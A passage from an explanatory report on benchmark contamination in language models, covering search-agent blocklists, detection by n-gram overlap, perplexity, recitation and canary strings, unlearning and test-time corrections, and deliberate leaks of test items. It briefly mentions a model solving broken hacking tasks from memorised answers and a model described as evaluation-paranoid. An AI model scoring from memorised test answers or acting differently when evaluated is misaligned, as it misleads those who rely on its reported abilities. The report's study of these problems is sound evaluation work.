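But different instructions may account for part of the gap. Without tools, the models were told to give their best guess. The search agents' usual instructions were to avoid unsupported speculation and to answer once they had enough information, so an agent that found no evidence may have been less willing to guess. The study doesn't separate this from the effect of the missing pages, so the 20-point average gap may overstate how much searching itself hurt performance.

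A normal blocklist removes far fewer useful pages than this experiment did. But a broad one could still push a score below what the agent would have achieved without a leak, and the evaluator might then attribute the whole drop to the leaked answers. To help separate the two effects, the evaluator could do a control run that blocks a similar number of comparable pages containing no test items, and see how far the score falls.

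Even a perfect block doesn't remove what the model remembers, so a score under blocking measures both the model's memory and what it can find on the unblocked web. The no-tools scores in *LiveBrowseComp* suggest that memory can contribute a lot, though they can't show whether the model is drawing on leaked items or broad general knowledge.

To reduce the role of memory, the same team wrote 335 new questions, each depending on a fact published in the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2 percent. With search, eleven models scored between 28 and 43 percent, compared with 51 to 77 percent on BrowseComp. Human searchers solved about 30 percent of the questions on each test, so the new questions don't seem harder to research.

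The rankings changed too, but with eleven models some of that could be chance. The new test will need the same protection as the old one, because the team has published it on Hugging Face and its facts will soon be old enough to appear in training data.

### What evaluators should publish

Readers of a score from a test with blocking need to know what the agent could reach and how the evaluator handled leaks. At a minimum, the evaluator should publish the date of the blocklist, the flagged items, and the scores before and after correcting for leaks.

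The blocklist's date matters because a list from March can't include a mirror posted in April. Listing the flagged items by identification number is enough, and it avoids repeating the questions. Other evaluators can then check whether the same items leak to their own agents, or recalculate older results without those items.

The two scores are hard to interpret unless the evaluator explains the correction method. An evaluator who reruns the flagged problems should also report the score with all of them marked wrong, which is easy to calculate and allows a fair comparison with results that used this stricter method. The model's score without tools is useful too, because it gives a rough idea of how much the model could have answered from memory.

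Anthropic's change logs for the two 4.6 models meet much of this standard. They give the number of flagged problems, both scores and the method of correction, but they don't identify the problems. Anthropic also published its blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam but didn't date the list itself. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 still included a blocklist for that benchmark.

Publishing a full blocklist tells readers where to find the leaked copies. To avoid this, an evaluator could publish only the date and a checksum, and give the list itself to auditors. The auditors could then use the checksum to confirm that they had received the list used in the test. With a fixed collection, an evaluator only has to name the version and the search engine to tell other evaluators what the agent could have found.

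## Finding out whether models were trained on the leaked items

Blocking the homework-help page doesn't change what a model learned from it in training, so the owner of the bakery benchmark also needs to find out which models trained on the page. The most direct check is to search a model's training data, which usually only the developer can do. Everyone else has to infer the answer from the model's behaviour, as OpenAI did for Claude and Gemini models when it audited SWE-bench Verified.

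### Narrowing the list of suspects

A model's training cutoff is the date of the newest text in its training data. If the bakery question first appeared online on 1 March, the owner can rule out any model with a January cutoff. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) treats examples that were online before a model's cutoff as possible contamination. Contamination isn't certain in these cases, because the developer's crawl may have missed the page or a filter may have removed it.

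An item's leak date and a model's training cutoff can both be misleading. The relevant leak date is when the item first appeared anywhere, which may be long before its owner noticed. Developers often state a single cutoff, but models are trained in several stages, and the later stages may use newer data.

However, the cutoff doesn't limit what a browsing agent can find. If the January model answers 405 with web access on, the owner can't tell whether it remembered the answer, looked it up or worked it out, so anyone testing for contaminated training has to turn web access off first.

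### Searching the training data

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). To check for n-gram overlap, a developer lists every n-gram in a test item and looks for the same runs in the training data. The bakery question has 24 words, so it contains 17 runs of eight. The first is "A bakery numbers its loaves from 1 to", the second is "bakery numbers its loaves from 1 to 500", and the last is "contains the digit 7 How many loaves remain". A page that quotes the whole question matches all 17.

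Suppose a blogger writes: "A baker labels some loaves 1 to 500 and discards any with a 7 in the number. How many are left?" The longest run of words this shares with the original is the four-word "1 to 500 and", so a search for shared runs of eight words, or even five, finds nothing. A model could learn the answer from the blog as well as from the original. A German translation would share little with the original except the numbers.

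Arena, which runs a public chatbot leaderboard, showed that embedding similarity, a method that compares numerical representations of texts, also fails to detect paraphrases and translations.

N-gram searches raise false alarms too, because exam questions are full of stock phrases. "Which of the following statements is true about" is eight words long and probably appears in thousands of unrelated tests. Searching for longer runs of words reduces these false alarms but is more likely to miss a lightly edited copy. Even a real match may be a page that quotes the question without its answer.

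*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a current version of this method. The team split each benchmark item into a question, an answer and any accompanying passage, so that a document containing only the question would score lower than one containing the whole item. Its software looked for runs of eight tokens from the questions, then extended each match token by token to find the full extent of the copied text. Rare runs counted more towards the score than common ones, which should reduce false alarms from stock phrases. Short items had to match more closely than long ones. The team removed the entire document if it scored 0.85 or higher.

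The highest rate for any dataset was 0.026 percent of documents, in a collection of instruction-following data. The rate was 0.01 percent or lower in 35 of the 37 datasets with any match. The table shows some of the removals and omits two datasets that the team had not finished cleaning.

| Benchmark | Matches removed | Documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 117,227 | 66,296 |
| MMLU-Pro | 49,468 | 32,728 |
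| GSM8K | 5,218 | 966 |
| Codeforces | 3,826 | 3,730 |
| MATH-500 | 1,619 | 1,462 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0 | 0 |

A model can be heavily exposed to a test even if only a small share of its training documents match it, because one document may contain many items. The 966 documents that matched GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, contained 5,218 matches with its 1,319 test questions. If the matches were spread evenly, the model would have seen each question about four times on every pass through the data.

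About 172,000 of the 197,149 matches scored 0.95 or higher, so most were near-exact copies. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its method can't find paraphrased or translated items, so near-exact copies would make up most of the matches even if people often reworded test items. Finding zero matches for GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, is therefore good evidence against close copies but little evidence against reworded ones.

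The team scanned its training data for all 208 benchmarks in its registry but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. Someone who tests the models on another benchmark can't assume that the data are free of it, but they can check most of the data, which the team has published.

### A rephrased copy of GPQA

Reworded GPQA questions got into the training data of Soofi S, an open German–English model, and its developers didn't notice until outsiders told them. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain the error in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. They had built a dataset, QA-base, that was supposed to contain paraphrased training questions from 25 standard benchmarks. Many benchmarks have a training split for practice and a test split for scoring. GPQA has only test questions, but they carry Hugging Face's default label, "train". The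 developers' software chose splits by label, so it included all the test questions, among them GPQA Diamond.

The training plan included ten complete passes through QA-base, in both English and machine-translated German. Even with this repetition, QA-base made up only about 0.05 percent of that training stage's data, and the GPQA questions were a fraction of that.

The developers tracked benchmark scores throughout the stage. GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 percent, or 22 more correct answers out of 198. HumanEval, a programming test, rose by 18.3 points and MMLU-STEM by 9.0, so the gain on GPQA didn't stand out. The final score wasn't suspiciously high either, since the best model on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard had reached 95.45 percent by September 2026.

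These figures cannot show how much of the 11-point gain came from the leaked questions. Finding out would take a second training run on the same data without those questions.

People who examined the published dataset spotted the questions shortly after its release. The developers confirmed this, checked the rest of QA-base, and found that the same mistake had also let in TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. They withdrew their GPQA scores, recalculated the averages for every model in their comparison, and released a corrected dataset. They don't list retraining the model among their corrections, so its weights presumably still reflect the questions.

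Their data selection software now also checks each benchmark against a list of the splits its creators intended for training, which would have prevented the mistake. A second safeguard, an n-gram search of the final training data, probably would not have caught it, because the questions were paraphrased.

Outsiders could find the problem only because the developers had published the dataset. For closed models, the public depends on developers to run the search and report what they find. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) urges them to do so.

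### Measuring how surprising an item is

Some tests need no training data, only the probability that the model gives to each token of a text. Anyone can compute these probabilities for a model with open weights, but many commercial services don't reveal them. The average surprise of a text with *T* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(token | all earlier tokens)

Training on a text lowers its *L*, so an unusually low value for the bakery question suggests that the model has seen it before.

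The evaluator needs something to compare an item's *L* with, since plain prose has a low *L* in any good model. One option is to write 19 rewordings of each item. If the model has never seen the item and all 20 versions are equally natural, the original will have the lowest *L* one time in 20. Over 100 items, that would happen about five times by chance, and the probability of it happening 20 or more times is about one in ten million.

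But the 20 versions may not be equally natural. A person usually writes the original with some care, while rewordings made in bulk can be clumsy, which raises their *L* and produces a false alarm.

Comparing a benchmark with unrelated text is even riskier. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on four corpora and tested them on ten benchmarks, mostly by checking which answer each model assigned the highest probability. They also measured how closely the word frequencies in each corpus matched those in each benchmark. On every benchmark, the models did better when their corpus was a closer match.

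They then trained models on documents from a single corpus, choosing those whose vocabulary best matched seven of the tests. Accuracy on those seven tests rose steadily as the selection became stricter, while accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend. This suggests that a model can assign high probability to benchmark text, and score well on it, because it was trained on a lot of similar writing, though the study did not test contamination detectors.

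These tests can also miss contamination. A model that was trained on the bakery page once, among trillions of tokens, may show no measurable effect. A model trained on paraphrases, as Soofi S was, may have learned the answers but show no preference for the original wording.

### Asking the model to recite an item

An evaluator who can only send a model questions can still run a completion probe by giving it the start of an item, such as "A bakery numbers its loaves from 1 to 500 and throws away every loaf", and asking for the rest. If the ending is hard to guess, an exact continuation suggests that the model has seen the text. This example is not ideal because its ending involves the number 7, a popular choice in number puzzles. A long passage of code or an unusual set of wrong answers would be better. Running the same probe on unpublished items shows how often the model gets an ending right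 by guessing.

The blog post *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual chat training, perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four of the 19 tasks tested. One of the four was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles. This is strong evidence that the model was trained on material from those four tasks. The model may also have been trained on the other 15, since a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. Recall tests can also miss contamination in chat models, because developers may train them not to reproduce long passages.

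False alarms are likely when an item quotes a well-known source. A model that completes a question built around a famous speech may have learned the speech from a history website.

A variation on this probe uses broken tasks. If a mistake in the test environment makes a task impossible, a model that still submits the right answer must have got it from somewhere else. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* cites a finding by the research lab Transluce that Claude 3.5 solved broken hacking tasks with memorised answers.

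### What a canary string can prove

Canary strings should make recitation easier to interpret. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces them to BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022. Its creators put a hexadecimal string in the task files and in discussions of the benchmark so that developers could filter out both. The makers of many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own canaries, so that a filter for the original would catch their files too.

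A string of 32 hexadecimal digits has 16³² possible values, or about 3 × 10³⁸, so a model can't guess the right one. If a model produces the string without web access, the string was almost certainly in its training data. The LessWrong post lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 among the models that have reproduced the BIG-bench canary.

*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, another post on the forum, concludes that Google probably trained on a wide range of benchmark data. But the model could have learned the canary without seeing any test items, because people also quote it in blog posts about AI evaluation. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* infers only that Google does not filter out the canary aggressively enough, and the evidence supports that.

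Google filters its training data by looking for the text of benchmark questions. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company does not filter by canary. If the text filter works, it could remove the items but leave in a blog post that contains the canary.

The more widely people quote a canary string, the weaker the evidence that a model which recites it trained on the benchmark items. The real rates are unknown, but suppose 90 percent of models that trained on BIG-bench items can recite the string, along with 60 percent of models that saw it only in blog posts. An evaluator who thought a model was 50 percent likely to have trained on the items should raise that estimate to only 60 percent after the model recites the string.

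A model's failure to recite the canary also proves little. Someone may have removed the string from a mirrored copy, as Han and colleagues saw with Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, or a developer could have deleted it and kept the questions. An owner who wants a more informative canary could create a new string that isn't based on the BIG-bench one and appears nowhere except the answer file.

### Comparing old items with new ones

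A model that has memorised a test should do worse on new questions of the same kind. OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces and said there was no contamination. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* recounts a later check in which GPT-4 solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems it was given and none of the more recent ones.

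Researchers have widely taken a drop in scores after the training cutoff as a sign of contamination. *A Natural Experiment on LLM Data Contamination in Code Generation*, for example, uses the cutoffs of GPT models to compare results on problems released at different times. The obvious risk of a false alarm is that the new problems may be harder. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) re-examines whether such a drop indicates contamination.

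The new items may be harder than the leaked ones, so an evaluator can run both sets on a second model whose training cutoff predates the leak. Suppose the suspect model scores 80 percent on the leaked items and 65 percent on the new ones, while the second model scores 60 and 55 percent. The new items seem to be about 5 points harder, which leaves 10 points of the suspect model's 15-point drop unexplained.

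Those 10 points might still be due to chance. With 200 items in each set, the margin of error on the difference between the two drops is about plus or minus 13 points, if the four scores vary independently. The evaluator would need about 800 items in each set to halve that margin. Writing that many good questions is expensive, and once the new items leak, the evaluator has to repeat the check with unpublished ones.

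Changing the existing items takes less work. *RustMizan* (2026), a benchmark for finding security flaws in Rust programs, tested this on deliberately contaminated models. Its creators trained copies of three small open models on the original test, then ran the contaminated and clean versions on the original and on several sets of altered programs. One kind of alteration, which they call benign, cut the inflation from contamination in a score for locating the faulty lines by up to 71.2 points out of 100.

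That is the best result among the three models, and training directly on the test gives a model much more exposure to it than a few pages in a crawl would. The result still shows that altered items can identify a model that has memorised the originals. They are less likely to identify one like Soofi S, which learned from paraphrases.

Comparing a model's scores on the leaked items with its scores on new or altered ones can also understate the leak's effect. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training on duplicates of some benchmark items, including reworded ones, improves a model's scores on other items from the same benchmark. If training on the leaked bakery questions also raises scores on unseen bakery questions, the gap between old and new scores will be smaller than the leak's full effect on the original test score. A small gap therefore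 doesn't show that the model never saw the original test.

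## Undoing contamination in a trained model

A developer that knows its model trained on the bakery page can try to correct the model or its score by retraining the model without the page, training it further on other data, using an unlearning algorithm, or adjusting its answers during the test.

### The score to recover

Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, write the goal as

Perf(M(*f*_con), *D*_test) ≈ Perf(*f*_clean, *D*_test)

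Here *f*_con is the contaminated model, *f*_clean is the same model trained without the leaked items, *D*_test is the benchmark, Perf is a score such as accuracy, and M is the correction. Chai and colleagues meant the formula for corrections made at test time, but it also applies to corrections that change the model's weights.

The score a model would have had without contamination is usually unknown, because the developer trained only one model, which is contaminated. Researchers get around this by contaminating a model on purpose. Chai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on general instructions mixed with benchmark items, repeating each item up to five times. They then fine-tuned a clean version on the same number of examples with no benchmark items. The clean version's score is the target for the correction, and any difference between it and the corrected score is called residual contamination.

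The target depends on how the researchers build the twin. When Chai and colleagues leaked part of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to Mistral-7B, the contaminated model answered 86 percent of other TruthfulQA questions correctly, against 27 percent for the twin. It had apparently learned something about the benchmark as a whole, perhaps its format, that the twin had not been trained on. Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026) avoid this in *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* by splitting each benchmark in half. They train the contaminated model on one half and the twin on the other, so the gap between them on the leaked half comes mostly from exposure to those particular questions.

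A corrected model should get leaked items right as often as a model that never trained on them. Suppose that models trained with the bakery page give the correct answer, 405, in 95 percent of training runs, and models trained without it do so in 60 percent. The page accounts for the 35-point difference, so a corrected model should still be right 60 percent of the time. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call this goal "untraining" and contrast it with removing a whole concept or behaviour, such as knowledge of how to make a weapon. Many papers use "unlearning" for both, but a method built to remove a whole concept could push a benchmark score far below that of a model trained without the leak.

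### Retraining without the items

The surest fix is to delete the leaked items from the training data and retrain from scratch. The new model is clean as long as the developer found every copy and close variant.

Even retraining doesn't give a single target, because two runs on the same data with different random seeds produce slightly different weights. Formal definitions therefore compare probabilities. In the version that Triantafillou and colleagues quote, a correction succeeds if, for every set *R* of possible weights,

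Pr[retrained model in *R*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[corrected model in *R*] + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, nobody can tell a corrected model from a retrained one. A benchmark owner could accept much less, since only the scores have to match.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes retraining a large language model as prohibitively costly, and few developers would do it to repair one benchmark score. Less retraining is needed if the leaked items entered the data at a known point. For example, the developers of Soofi S traced their leaked GPQA questions to one dataset in one training stage. They could in principle go back to a copy of the model saved before that stage and repeat only the training from there, without the leaked questions.

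### Forgetting through further training

A model can also lose leaked answers by training on other data. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training data of small models, then compared accuracy on those questions with accuracy on 10,000 held-out questions. They measured training in units of 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb known as the Chinchilla ratio. For a 124-million-parameter model, one unit is about 2.5 billion tokens.

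The model saw the leaked questions in the second unit of training data, some of them 144 times. One unit later, it was still more accurate on the leaked questions than on other questions. After five units of clean data, the difference had disappeared, even for the questions it had seen 144 times.

The same team added four benchmarks, four times each, to the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. Continuing training for 13 percent of the remaining schedule removed 87 percent of that gain, leaving about 2 points. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the small-model experiment in another training run and also found significant forgetting.

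Forgetting depended on new data. When Bordt and colleagues trained the small model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its advantage on the leaked questions levelled off above zero. Questions spread evenly through training also left a stronger trace than those concentrated near the beginning or end. A benchmark that appears in successive crawls may therefore be harder to forget than one a developer included once by mistake.

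Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step. With a constant learning rate γ and decay setting λ, the share of an update that remains after *T* further steps is

*w* = (1 − γλ)^*T*

If γ is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, each step removes 0.003 percent of what remains of an earlier update, and about 1 percent of the update is left after 153,000 steps. In the team's experiments, models forgot questions faster than this formula implies. Using published or assumed training settings, the team estimated that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40 percent of its training data, and that Llama 3 405B, a much larger model from Meta, had probably forgotten the first 10 percent. This forgetting helps little with a recent leak, which is more likely to be in the data from late in training.

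A contaminated model may still hold the leaked answers after its score advantage has disappeared. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, trained four models with up to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens, and put five copies of two tests, GSM8K and the programming test MBPP, into the first 2 billion. The models' scores jumped, then fell almost to the level of matching models trained without the tests. The researchers then gave both sets of models the kind of training that developers use to finish a model, with no test items in it. In nearly every case, the contaminated model then led by more than 2 points, and the largest lead was about 4.

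These leads are small relative to the tests' sampling error. For scores near 50 percent on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between two models is about 3.8 points, not counting variation between training runs. But nearly all the leads are in the same direction, so together they are stronger evidence than any single comparison. They also come from a more realistic case than the OLMo experiment, which stopped before any finishing stage.

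The results also depended on the type of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions, the contaminated models outscored uncontaminated ones only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, they also did better on related tests that had not leaked, so some of the gain may have been real skill. But the related mathematics test consists of edited GSM8K questions, so a gain there is only modest evidence of broader ability.

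Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, found that fine-tuning had a different effect. They trained models with up to 344 million parameters on data containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the competition problem set MATH. Up to ten copies hardly changed the scores. With more than ten, fine-tuning on MATH's practice problems made the models worse at predicting the test solutions, apparently because they forgot what they had memorised. Both results may be right, because the two studies used different measures and introduced the leak at different points in training. Developers therefore can't assume that fine-tuning will undo contamination.

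Further training can also hide contamination without reducing it. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a detector initially ranked leaked items above clean ones about 91 percent of the time. After the model went through 280 steps of reinforcement learning, the detector did little better than chance, although the model's scores had gone up.

### Unlearning algorithms

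Unlearning algorithms make a short, targeted change to a trained model. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the leaked text less likely. On its own this soon damages everything else the model can do, so many versions also train on data the model should keep. They minimise

−(loss on leaked items) + *k* × (loss on data to keep)

where *k* sets the balance. The first term has no lower limit, so the algorithm keeps pushing the model to do worse on the leaked items long after it has passed the clean level.

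In *SALAD*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) tried six unlearning methods on models they had contaminated with tests of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Each model unlearned one benchmark and was then tested on another. With one attempt per problem, the clean model scored 38. The model treated with gradient ascent scored 48 after one pass through the unlearning data, 3 after two and 0 after three. Two gentler methods, RMU and SimNPO, scored 35 and 32 after three passes. These scores measure damage to the model's general ability, not how close any method came to the clean score on the leaked test.

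That damage can be easy to miss. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared 12 methods and found that similar amounts of forgetting could come with very different side effects. When they used RMU to remove hazardous biology and hacking knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose about 10,000-fold on the targeted text. It also rose about 100-fold on related text that the model was supposed to keep, but did not rise on general text. A developer who checked only general text would have missed the damage to related text. If the model were unlearning a chemistry benchmark, the related text would be ordinary chemistry, which the benchmark is meant to measure.

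The list of items to unlearn has to match what the model memorised. *Confess What You Know* (2026) found that an incomplete list leaves memorised items behind, and that asking a model to forget things it never learned severely damages its other abilities. Unlearning the whole benchmark as a precaution could therefore damage the model if it had memorised only part of it.

Sun and colleagues designed a method for cases where nobody knows which items leaked. It works on multiple-choice questions in four steps.

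1. Train five copies of the contaminated model on the same data in different random orders.
2. For each question, record the probability that each copy gives to the correct answer, and calculate the standard deviation σ of the five figures. Memorised answers tend to vary more, because memorisation depends on when an item came up in training.
3. If the model is confident enough in the correct answer, multiply that answer's probability by 1 − 2σ. Divide the probability this frees among the other options, in proportion to what they already have.
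4. Fine-tune the model to produce the adjusted probabilities.

Suppose the bakery question has four options, and the model gives 405 a probability of 0.90 and the wrong answers 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. If σ is 0.3, the method multiplies 0.90 by 0.4 to get 0.36. The wrong answers rise to about 0.38, 0.19 and 0.06, so the model now picks a wrong answer. With a σ of 0.05, the probability of 405 would fall only to 0.81, and the model would still answer correctly.

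The team tested the method on two models with 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5, using MMLU-Pro and a multiple-choice version of MATH. Contamination had raised accuracy on the leaked half of each benchmark by 17 to 25 points. Unlearning removed about half of that gain in all four combinations of model and benchmark, leaving 9 to 13 points. It also lowered accuracy on the unleaked half by 7 to 9 points. This drop is unsurprising because the method can lower the probability of a correct answer but never raise it, so it can only reduce accuracy on clean items it wrongly treats as memorised.

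Making five contaminated copies was practical here because the team introduced the leak during fine-tuning and trained only a small set of extra weights for each copy. If a leak entered during a model's main training, making five copies from scratch would take about as much compute as retraining the model five times, when a single clean retraining would solve the problem.

### Whether it matters that the answers can return

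Material that a model has been made to forget often comes back after a little more training. Xu and colleagues used six methods to make Yi-6B, an open model, forget a collection of texts. One method cut the model's accuracy on those texts from 78.9 percent to between 66 and 71 percent, depending on the learning rate. A single round of fine-tuning on the same texts brought accuracy back to about 77 percent.

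Recovery of this kind is weak evidence that the model had kept the material, since a clean model would also learn from being shown the texts. Recovery after training on unrelated data is stronger evidence. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the names of invented authors, then fine-tuned it on questions about other authors. The model recalled the names when the new questions had the same form as the forgotten ones. Questions in a different form restored much less, even when they were about the forgotten authors. This is a problem for benchmarks because a developer may well fine-tune a model on harmless practice questions in the format of the test.

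Compression can have a similar effect. Developers often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and rounding can erase an unlearning change smaller than half the rounding step. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that rounding to 4 bits restored more than 80 percent of the unlearned knowledge in some settings.

Recovery is not inevitable, though. *KUDA* (2026) presents an unlearning method that withstood the same kind of compression. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reduced recovery by targeting parts of the model's internal representations where later training is less likely to reverse the changes. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that recovery was strong when an attacker had the forgotten examples and far weaker when the attacker had only indirect substitutes.

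Whether removed data can be recovered matters less for a fair score than for secrecy. A developer trying to remove weapon instructions from a model has to assume that someone will work hard to get them back. A benchmark owner only needs the model to answer the test like a model that never saw the leaked data, and nobody will retrain it between questions to recover that data. If it does answer that way, the score is fair even if some trace of the leak remains in the weights.

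A model's test score after unlearning applies only to the version tested, because later fine-tuning or compression may bring the leaked answers back. The developer should therefore unlearn the items after all other training, and the evaluator should test the model in the compressed form that people will use.

### Correcting answers at test time

An evaluator can correct a model's answers during the test without changing its weights. Chai and colleagues do this with a method called DeconIEP. A language model first converts each token of a question into a list of numbers, called an embedding. DeconIEP uses a small second network to shift those numbers slightly, by at most 0.001 each in the main experiments, without changing the question's wording.

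To train the second network, the evaluator needs a reference model that had less exposure to the test, usually the version of the contaminated model from before fine-tuning. Both models answer 400 benchmark questions that are not in the final test. Training adjusts the shifts until the contaminated model's answers resemble the reference model's. The method works only with open access to the model's internals. It could also hide real progress, because it makes the model's answers more like those of an earlier version.

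The table gives accuracy on leaked items that each model had seen three times.

| Model and test | Clean twin | Contaminated | After DeconIEP | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MMLU | 45.1% | 89.2% | 45.8% | 0.7 points |
| Qwen2.5, MMLU | 67.0% | 90.5% | 78.5% | 11.5 points |
| Llama 3, MMLU | 57.6% | 92.1% | 74.1% | 16.5 points |
| Mistral, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 97.6% | 53.3% | 24.6 points |
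| Qwen2.5, TruthfulQA | 55.5% | 97.6% | 62.0% | 6.5 points |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 47.4% | 98.6% | 53.6% | 6.2 points |

DeconIEP removed much of the inflation, but an evaluator without an uncontaminated version of the model for comparison couldn't tell whether the remaining error was 1 point or 25. Allowing larger shifts reduced the error for Llama 3 to about 3 points on both tests but weakened its other abilities more.

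Chai and colleagues measured the loss in performance on a different benchmark from the leaked one and found it was 1 to 4 points in the main experiments. When Sun and colleagues tried DeconIEP on their own smaller models, accuracy on unleaked questions from the same benchmark as the leaked ones fell by 10 to 11 points. The models and training data differed, so this isn't an exact replication, but testing on unleaked questions from the same benchmark is closer to what an evaluator needs to know.

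Sun and colleagues also have a test-time version of their method, called debiasing, which scores the adjusted probabilities directly, without fine-tuning. As a simpler comparison, they reworded each question, shuffled its options, and averaged the model's answers over three versions.

The next table gives their results for Llama-3.2 on MMLU-Pro. The last two columns, calculated from the first two, show the error in the total score if half or a tenth of the items had leaked, assuming the effect on each kind of item stays the same.

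| Correction | Accuracy, leaked half | Accuracy, other half | Error if half leaked | Error if a tenth leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 43.4% | 42.2% | 0 | 0 |
| None | 60.6% | 42.2% | +8.6 | +1.7 |
| Rewording and shuffling | 51.8% | 41.5% | +3.9 | +0.2 |
| Unlearning | 52.1% | 33.3% | −0.1 | −7.1 |
| Debiasing | 43.7% | 30.0% | −6.0 | −11.0 |
| DeconIEP | 42.7% | 32.0% | −5.5 | −9.3 |

Debiasing and DeconIEP come within a point of the target on the leaked half, but they lower the score on the other half so much that the total is too low. Unlearning gets the total almost exactly right when half the items have leaked, but only because two errors of about 9 points cancel. If a tenth had leaked, all three methods would make the total less accurate. Unlearning improves the total only if more than about a quarter of the items have leaked.

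Rewording and shuffling is the safest choice when the evaluator doesn't know how much leaked. It hardly affects clean items and needs no access to the weights. With half the items leaked, it reduced the error from 10–12 points to 1.5–3.4 points in the other three combinations of model and benchmark. But it did not make the model's answers to individual questions more like the clean model's, so it is better suited to correcting an overall score than to finding out which problems a model can solve.

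Most of that benefit seems to come from the shuffling. With rewording alone, Llama-3.2's accuracy on the leaked half fell only from 60.6 to 58.1 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording completely removed the gain from contamination, but their models were too small to solve MATH problems and had memorised solutions word for word. A more capable model can associate the answer with the meaning of the question, so it would still answer 405 if the question said buns instead of loaves.

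### Released weights and successor models

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace the contaminated version with a corrected one. It can't do this once it has published the weights. As Chai and colleagues point out, anyone can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it, merge it with others and redistribute it. Even if the developer posts a corrected version, the old one remains on other people's machines, and models already built from it may have inherited the leaked answers. Evaluators then need to record exactly which version they tested, for instance by publishing a checksum of the weights.

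Unlearning also changes only one set of weights and leaves the training corpus as it was. If the developer trains the next model from scratch on the same corpus, the bakery page will be in its training data too. If the developer starts from the old weights, the new model inherits whatever unlearning failed to remove, and further training may revive it.

The successor may gain more from the same leak. When Bordt and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies of a question raised accuracy by 5 points in the smallest model and 20 points in the largest, which had 1.6 billion parameters. Training on more data shrinks the gain, so a successor that is larger and also trains on far more text could gain more or less.

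A developer can prevent contamination in the next model by removing the leaked items from the corpus before training. A filter will miss some reworded copies, and each crawl may add new ones. But cleaning the corpus protects every later model trained on it, whereas unlearning and test-time corrections have to be repeated for each model.

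## When the leak is deliberate

The steps described so far work best when the people holding copies don't mind losing them. A user who mirrored the bakery benchmark for convenience will probably delete it when asked, but someone who leaked it on purpose can keep the file, post it again, reword the questions or mix in false answers.

### Who leaks on purpose

| Who | Possible reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
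| Insider or contributor | A grievance, or a wish to expose flaws in the test | Documented for school exams |
| Protester | To discredit the test or end its use | Documented for school exams |
| Seller | Money | Documented for an AI company's stolen files, which may not include test answers |
| Rival | To spoil a test on which a competitor does well | Hypothetical |
| Developer | A higher score | Exposure documented, intent only alleged |
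| Owner | To let outsiders check past results | Ordinary practice with retired tests |

Documented cases are few, and the clearest come from school exams. In 1999 George Schmidt, a Chicago teacher who edited a newspaper for teachers, printed six of the city's new exams because he thought they were bad. According to the appeal court's ruling, *Chicago Board of Education v. Substance, Inc.* (Posner, 2003), the school board could then no longer reuse those questions, which it needed to do to validate the exams. The district's lawyer put the damage at $400,000 and a year's delay (Education Week, 2004).

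In May 2016, Celia Oyler, an education professor, posted an anonymous teacher's critique of the fourth-grade PARCC exam. The critique included three questions from the exam, which many pupils were taking that spring. A year earlier, someone had posted photographs of New York's state English test to a Facebook group critical of such testing (Gewertz, 2015, *New York Exam Leaked, Opt-Outs Mount*).

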